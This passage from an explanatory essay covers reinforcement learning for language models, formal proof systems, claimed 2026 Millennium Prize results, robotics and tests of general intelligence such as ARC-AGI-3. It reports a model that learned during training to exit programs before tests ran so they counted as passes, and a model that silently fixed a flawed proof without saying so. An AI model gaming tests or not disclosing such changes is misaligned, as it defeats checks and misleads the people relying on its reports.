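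average of min[ρA, clip(ρ)A] − β × (distance from a reference model)

where "clip" holds ρ between, say, 0.8 and 1.2. If a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.30, the update gains from raising it to 0.36 but no further. The last term discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier version of itself.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, partly on readable examples before and between rounds of RL. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues point out that the pretrained model already wrote passages in which it stopped and corrected itself. The model had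 learned this behavior from text, and RL made it more frequent.

### AlphaProof: proofs as an environment

A checker that looks only at the final answer can reward bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, requires every step to be valid. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks the whole argument for gaps, using fundamental logical axioms.

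DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest descendant of AlphaZero among systems that start from text. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how DeepMind turned Lean into an environment for it. The state is what remains to be proved, and an action is a *tactic*, a line of Lean code that transforms or splits the goal. To prove that n(n + 1) is always even, for example, one tactic might split the problem into the cases where n is even and where n is odd. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so shorter proofs get a higher total. When a tactic splits the goal, AlphaProof has to prove every part, so its search gives the split the value of its hardest part.

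AlphaProof combines a network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. Most chess positions have a few dozen legal moves, but a tactic can be almost any line of code, so AlphaProof had to start from human knowledge. Its network trained first on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.

AlphaProof needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the researchers used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, and some produced false statements. AlphaProof could still learn from these because it tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean checked the result either way.

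For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the original. This is a kind of learning after deployment, although it serves only one problem at a time.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved completely. It failed on both combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2, another DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal standard and one point short of gold. The comparison with the contestants is loose, because people translated the problems into Lean and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

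A year later, other systems using Lean had caught up. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops the language, lists a gold-medal result for Harmonic's Aristotle and a silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover in July 2025. That summer an advanced version of Gemini also reached gold within the contest's time limit, writing its proofs in English. A formal checker was therefore no longer necessary to produce proofs of that standard, though it remained the best way to confirm that they were correct.

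### Does the training add knowledge?

Researchers disagree about what RL adds to a pretrained model. It may teach the model to solve new problems, or it may only make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

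pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the pretrained model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the RL-trained model averages only 50% across the two.

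Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. By contrast, training a model on the answers of a stronger one let it solve problems it could not solve before.

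One reply is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program choosing at random would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one within 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the pretrained models' reasoning by hand and usually found at least one valid solution, even to very hard problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and a second language model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the pretrained model on recent AIME problems, however many attempts both had. This result depends on how well the second model judges reasoning.

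Another reply is that the RL runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model almost always solved some of the puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, long training narrowed the range it could solve with many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

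The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain why both sides have evidence. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 125 groups of eight attempts will contain a success. A short run therefore mostly reinforces what the model already does fairly often. A longer run can make rare successes common, and the model can then combine them into solutions it would almost never have produced before.

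Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such combinations under controlled conditions in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each one separately. RL on problems that combined two functions then made the model better at combining three or more, which it had never practised. These exact problems could not have been in its pretraining text, so it must have learned something about combining functions from RL. But it already knew every function, so RL didn't have to supply new facts.

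In other cases RL seems to have added very little. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports that one Qwen model gained about 21 percentage points on a mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. Random rewards did not work with other families of models. A higher score after RL is therefore weak evidence of new knowledge unless researchers know what the model could do beforehand.

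### SIMA 2: from text back to worlds

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, applies a pretrained model to video games, the kind of environment in which deep RL began. The agent, a Gemini language model, plays 3D games from the screen image with a virtual keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's code. Its text training lets it follow instructions that name things indirectly, such as "go to the house that's the colour of a ripe tomato", and explain what it is about to do.

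DeepMind first trained SIMA 2 on recordings of people playing, with descriptions of what they were doing. SIMA 2 then practised by itself, attempting tasks proposed by one Gemini model while another scored recordings of its attempts. DeepMind used the scored attempts to train the next version, which could complete tasks that earlier versions had failed. The same cycle worked in scenes generated by Genie 3, so learned models supplied the environment as well as the tasks and scores.

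The original SIMA completed 31% of its test tasks in familiar games. SIMA 2 roughly doubled that, while people completed about 70%. DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 on two games it had never played, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. It did better than the original, which could do very little in either game, but succeeded far less often than in familiar games. The agent had learned from pretraining on text what an axe and a campfire are for, but in an unfamiliar game it still had to work out how to use them through a keyboard.

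DeepMind acknowledges that SIMA 2 struggles with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking that the goal has been reached. It remembers only a short stretch of play, because a longer memory would make it respond too slowly. It also still has trouble with precise control and with reliably understanding complicated scenes.

SIMA 2's rewards are less reliable than AlphaProof's because a Gemini model judges from a recording whether the task was done, which doesn't prove that it was. If the Gemini model wrongly classifies standing beside a tree as chopping it down, SIMA 2 will learn to stand beside trees. If Genie 3 simulates physics incorrectly, both SIMA 2 and the Gemini model may fail to detect the error.

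### Two Millennium Prize claims

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute set prizes of $1 million in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In compact form, the force f on a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν is

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

For a flow that speeds up without limit, one can calculate the force that would produce it, but normally that force would become infinite too. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a shrinking, stretching vortex in which the terms that add up to the force grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. The fluid starts at rest and its total energy stays finite, yet its speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

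This proves two of the four statements in the official problem, C and D, both of which allow an outside force. According to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), which rewrites an older exact solution in the variables of the new one, the result does not address the versions without such a force. Mathematicians still don't know whether a fluid can do the same without an outside force.

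OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on an unreleased model, and they found the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a released model, took another 17 hours to write a version in Lean and have it checked. Human mathematics contributed a great deal. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities by stacking infinitely many well-behaved flows. OpenAI's staff also passed useful results between groups of agents and moved agents to the problem that looked most promising.

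Lean's check gives strong support to the theorem but less to the 166-page written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean version and finds that they sometimes prove different things. For example, one lemma in the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and sums a different series. The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean has not checked OpenAI's written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

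*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) rewrites the construction of the vortex in more readable form and calls OpenAI's work "a major advance". The vortex satisfies the equations only approximately, and *Part II* (2026) covers the rapid pulses that cancel the remaining error. On 20 November, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had yet to be fully vetted. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

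The same article also reported a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and Claude, the company's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from the trivial ones, have a real part of exactly ½. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In August, Anthropic had published a smaller result about the zeta function. Claude had found that result when asked to try to settle the hypothesis.

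Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional proof. The next day, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two groups used several checkers, some written in other programming languages, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to affect all. They also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, in case the original files contained code that could interfere.

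Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had already verified the proof on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks. According to his published log, all 175,187 modules compiled. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that two comparison tools matched the statement to Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis. This match rules out a valid proof of a subtly easier statement, which would also compile. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, including one of the full exported proof with Lean's standard kernel.

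The verified theorems also cover a generalised form of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family related to Riemann's, but not the broader conjectures about other functions. So many independent checks seem unlikely to all be wrong about the classical hypothesis. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, observed that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge says that he has not mastered all the mathematics. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award him the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

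Neither result settles the dispute over what RL adds. OpenAI disclosed very little in its announcement about how it trained the model, and running 10,000 agents for days is also a way to make an enormous number of attempts. The two claims do establish that models trained on human writing can now reach important results that no human had written down, at least where a program can check every step.

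### Software, where the checks are weaker

Both proofs are also large pieces of software. Lean code that compiles without gaps is sure to prove its formal statement, though people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. Most programs have no such guarantee, so developers rely on tests that cover only some cases. Tests can still serve as a reward. In *DeepSWE* (2025), Luo and colleagues used RL to train an open model to repair faults in real software projects, counting a repair as successful if it passed the project's tests. After about 200 training steps, the model's success rate on held-out repairs had risen from 23% to 42%.

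A model can also learn to pass the tests without solving the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned, during RL on programming tasks, to make the program exit before the tests ran, which the system counted as a pass. The trick became widespread during training until the researchers fixed the environment. This resembles CoinRun, where running right earned the same reward as fetching the coin, except that here the reward itself was wrong.

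The results in mathematics may carry over less well to programming tasks where success can't be checked automatically. GPT-6 Astra could turn a 166-page proof into working Lean code in 17 hours partly because Lean rejected every mistake. A company that asks for a better booking system has no similar program to check whether customers will find it easier to use.

### Robots that learn by practice

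NDTV (2026) reported that two days after the Riemann announcement, Yann LeCun contrasted it with the state of driving and household robots. Measured results in robotics are mixed. RL has produced excellent performance on narrow physical skills, especially with a good simulator. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a drone in simulation, corrected the simulator with data from real flights, and raced the drone against three human champions. It won 15 of 25 races. But they had trained it for that particular track, and human pilots coped better with crashes and changes in the light.

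Handling objects is harder to simulate, so researchers often train on the robot itself. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, with a person stepping in to correct the robot's mistakes. Their robots learned tasks such as fitting a memory card into a circuit board and a belt onto pulleys, and achieved near-perfect success on most tasks within one to two and a half hours of practice. This is much more sample efficient than Atari agents, but each policy could do only one task.

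Robots meant for a wider range of tasks now start from pretraining, as language models do. A *vision-language-action model* is a network trained on pictures and text, then trained further to output a robot's movements, mostly by imitating recordings of people operating the robot. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence improved such a model with RL, using the model's own attempts and human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. The robots were reliable enough to be useful, but only on a few chosen tasks that they had practised.

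Robots do much worse over a wide range of housework. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household activities in a simulated home. Many of them take several minutes and involve moving from room to room. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) reports that the winning system scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which plans with a learned model instead of imitating people, picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts in laboratories it had never seen, but each task took only a few simple movements.

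These robotics results all date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since. But physical practice is still slow. In the 88 hours that OpenAI's agents needed for the Navier–Stokes proof, a robot that tried a task once a minute would make 5,280 attempts. After each attempt, a person or machine would also have to put the objects back and judge whether the robot had succeeded.

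## What general intelligence means and how it is tested

Language models can now prove theorems no person had proved, while robots still have trouble with ordinary housework. How close these systems are to general intelligence depends on which abilities the term covers and how well a machine has to perform.

Breadth and level of ability are separate. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when models mastered language, because people can ask such a model to do an open-ended range of things. By that standard, AGI is several years old. Joscha Bach, who was working on AGI before the AI companies adopted the term, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less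 than a person and still learn and reason better. The two differ over whether to judge a system by what it can do or by how much it had to read to get there, and formal definitions of intelligence differ in a similar way.

### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, and the definition uses the same set-up as reinforcement learning. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

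Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of [2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)]

The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as IQ tests do. For example, the expected answer for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next.

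Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one that takes 3 bits to describe and a chess-like one that takes 10. Their weights would be 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. A chess specialist that earns 0.1 in the simple environment and 0.9 in the chess-like one scores 0.0125 + 0.0009 = 0.0134. A basic learner that earns 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.1 + 0.0001 = 0.1001, about seven times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a simple program that just keeps a table of which actions have brought reward.

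Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. Finding K for an environment requires running every shorter program to see whether it gives the same description. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the measure as only a theoretical definition and attempts a practical estimate.

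*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the weights strongly favor the simplest problems. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another gets about 10⁻³⁰ times the weight, so the ability to run a hospital would hardly affect an agent's score. The weights also depend on the programming language, because the same environment can take a longer program to describe in one language than in another. Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable languages to be small, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

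The measure also sets no threshold for general intelligence. It ranks agents, with Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI at the top.

### Efficiency in learning something new

Legg and Hutter's formula takes no direct account of how an agent came by its skill. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this central in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from them. Without the weights he gives to different tasks and levels of skill, his formula is roughly

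intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Suppose two agents each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at an equally unfamiliar game. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other 990, the denominators (knowledge plus experience) are 20 and 1,000, so the first agent is 50 times as intelligent by this measure. DQN's 924 hours of Frostbite would greatly lower its score. Chollet defines these quantities using program lengths, so his formula cannot be computed exactly either, but researchers can apply the idea by giving people and machines the same unfamiliar task and comparing how much experience each needs.

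Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds such tests. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has more complicated rules. The foundation believes AI companies have since trained their models on many similar puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, Gemini 3 used the numbers that ARC puzzles usually assign to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither those numbers nor ARC.

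### A game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's third test, which consists of original games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts.

An ARC-AGI-3 player starts without knowing the rules or the goal. The player has to try actions, watch what changes, and infer the goal from clues in the picture and from what completes a level. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They meant the only useful prior knowledge to be simple ideas that everyone has, such as that objects persist and collide or that some things pursue goals. Exploratory moves count toward the score, whereas WorldTest lets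 agents explore freely before it scores them.

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game without preparation, and accepted a game only if at least two of them completed every level. When it states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers solved each one. A typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

The score for a level compares the number of actions:

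level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the AI took)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An AI that beats the baseline can earn only a small bonus. Later levels have more weight, from 1/15 for the first level of a five-level game to 5/15 for the last. An AI that matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two and never completes the fifth would get (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 32%.

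The official test stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions as people needed on a level. An AI that completed every level at that limit would still score 4%. At the launch in March 2026, the best language model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it must have completed very few levels.

Deep RL had done better in a preview contest in 2025. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, used a convolutional network and RL to predict which actions would change the picture, much like UNREAL's pixel control. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, but it explored as much as possible so that it might find a winning combination by chance.

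Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions and 99.9% under different ones.

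### Two scores for the same model

The conditions differ in the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a model using the Standard harness carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

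| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra far more than extra reasoning effort did. Games can last for hundreds of moves, and a model that works out a rule but doesn't write it down may have to work it out again. OpenAI had already argued for a harness that keeps earlier reasoning in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

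The adapter seems the fairer way to compare Astra with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. ARC Prize describes the adapter as managing memory rather than supplying strategies for the games, though Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. Harnesses designed around particular games are less informative. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

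With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize also studied Astra's notes, which recorded positions, rules and plans in a shorthand the model had made up. One entry gave the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. Astra had written down part of its world model, whereas researchers had needed probes to read the Sokoban agent's plans. Gary Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in a post that the forum user gleem quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

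ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of what Chollet's formula includes. It counts actions within the game but not the training that came before, and ARC Prize doesn't say whether Astra had trained on similar games. Computing costs don't affect the score either. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game before bonuses. Bach's objection that current models need too much data and computation therefore still stands.

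ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The benchmark's games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that ARC-AGI-3 measures only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. He doubts that any single test could cover general intelligence.

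### Levels and lists of abilities

DeepMind researchers proposed a scale instead of a single pass mark. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues classify a system as narrow or general, and separately rate its performance:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
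| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues rate AlphaZero as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI, the lowest general level. To be competent AGI, a system would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. "Skilled" means having the skill being tested, so a test of English writing would compare a system only with people who can write English.

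A system can rank at a high percentile and still have serious weaknesses. KataGo plays better than the best professionals in ordinary games but loses to an amateur who knows how to surround a ring of stones. Morris and colleagues also did not specify a list of tasks, so two people using their scale could disagree about a system's level.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten broad abilities to test, based on a theory that psychologists developed from more than a century of results on human mental tests. Each ability is worth ten points, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI.

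| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zeros for storing memories reflect the problem of continual learning. To score above zero, a system must keep new information from recent experience, such as the plot of a film or a user's corrections. The equal weights make the total hard to interpret, because a system that could store no new memories would still score 90% if it were perfect at everything else.

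Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores for only these two models on their website. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, with software that lets it work as an agent. This raises the same problem as the two harnesses, because it is unclear whether notes that a program stores for a model count as the model's own memory.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by work instead of mental abilities, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). A system could meet this definition without thinking like a person. Well-educated adults who could do only a few jobs would fall short of it. The definition does not specify how to count jobs or whether physical work is included.

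### Whether the body can be left out

Morris and colleagues do not require physical skills for AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues exclude them, but older ideas of machine intelligence often included them. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. It also describes the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

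In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions whether the cognitive side of intelligence can be separated from the rest and reproduced in a machine without a body. She says many people who study biological intelligence doubt that it can. Psychologists have found that important parts of human thought depend on physical and emotional experience, and people also rely on their society and culture.

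The ten-ability list shows how hard it is to test a mind separately from its equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". But their speed tests include reaction time and how quickly and accurately a system can move a pointer, which both depend partly on the system's equipment.

People who become paralysed can still reason, so intelligence does not require movement once it has developed. Mitchell's objection is harder to answer when applied to how intelligence develops. Language models have learned a great deal of mathematics without bodies, but they learned it from text written by people with bodies. The poor results of household robots are consistent with her view, but a shortage of training data or clumsy hardware could also explain them.

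### Tests that Astra has and hasn't taken

After OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI had arrived, the AGI Society, a research organisation, checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man had given a definition of AGI or a test for it, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Astra's strongest direct result is on ARC-AGI-3, which has a human baseline to beat. OpenAI also reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It reports lower scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions (57.2%), and AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step work (41.4%). None of these tests has a passing score that would establish general intelligence.

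The AGI Society relies on results from earlier GPT models for both Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, and the Lovelace test, in which a system must create something its designers cannot explain from the system's design. It also points out that another OpenAI model, not Astra, found the Navier–Stokes proof.

Astra has no body, so it cannot take the coffee test without a robot. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the AGI Society separates abilities with no comparable test results from those with direct evidence, because a missing test does not show that a system would fail. It also reports that the society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support calling Astra AGI.

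The comparison also includes ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that succeeding at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

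Astra has come close to two of them. One is to master the basics of almost any new video game within hours, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 are much simpler than most commercial ones. The other is to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can verify. Astra produced a Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean version sometimes proved different things from the written one. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports Marcus's view that Astra has advanced in areas such as programming but still falls short of the usual definitions of AGI.

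### Astra under four definitions

On DeepMind's scale, Astra is at least an emerging AGI, since the much weaker ChatGPT of 2023 already qualified. It may be competent, but nobody has published a comparison with skilled adults over a wide enough range of tasks to show this. The research firm Forrester calls Astra an early form of "competent AGI", according to Diario TI, but it uses its own criteria, which allow for close human supervision. Its analysts also acknowledge that Astra's learning lasts only for a session.

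ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Astra, with the adapter, meets this efficiency standard in small games with fixed rules. This is strong evidence for one kind of learning, but it doesn't show that Astra can learn skills such as nursing a patient or managing a team, where goals conflict and feedback may take months.

Astra has no published score on the ten abilities. If it forgets what it learns at the end of each session, it would lose most or all of the points for storing memories, so it would not reach 100% even if it were perfect at everything else. It could still qualify if evaluators counted external notes as part of the system and Astra used them well enough.

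The published evidence also doesn't show that Astra meets OpenAI's own definition. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores show that it can do a good deal of office work by itself, but not that it does most paid work better than people. If the definition includes physical work, Astra would also need robots that can do it.

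## Arguments over whether learning from experience is enough

Researchers who agree that Astra falls short of general intelligence still disagree about what kind of learning would close the gap. Some believe an agent needs only a reward and a rich enough world. Others would start with human text, video, or symbolic rules that designers build in.

### One reward in a rich world

David Silver, a central figure in DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, has made the boldest case for reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that maximising reward can produce general intelligence. They reason that rich environments make many abilities useful for gaining reward, and that a strong enough learner will find those abilities. One of their examples is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do so, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where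 to hide them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them.

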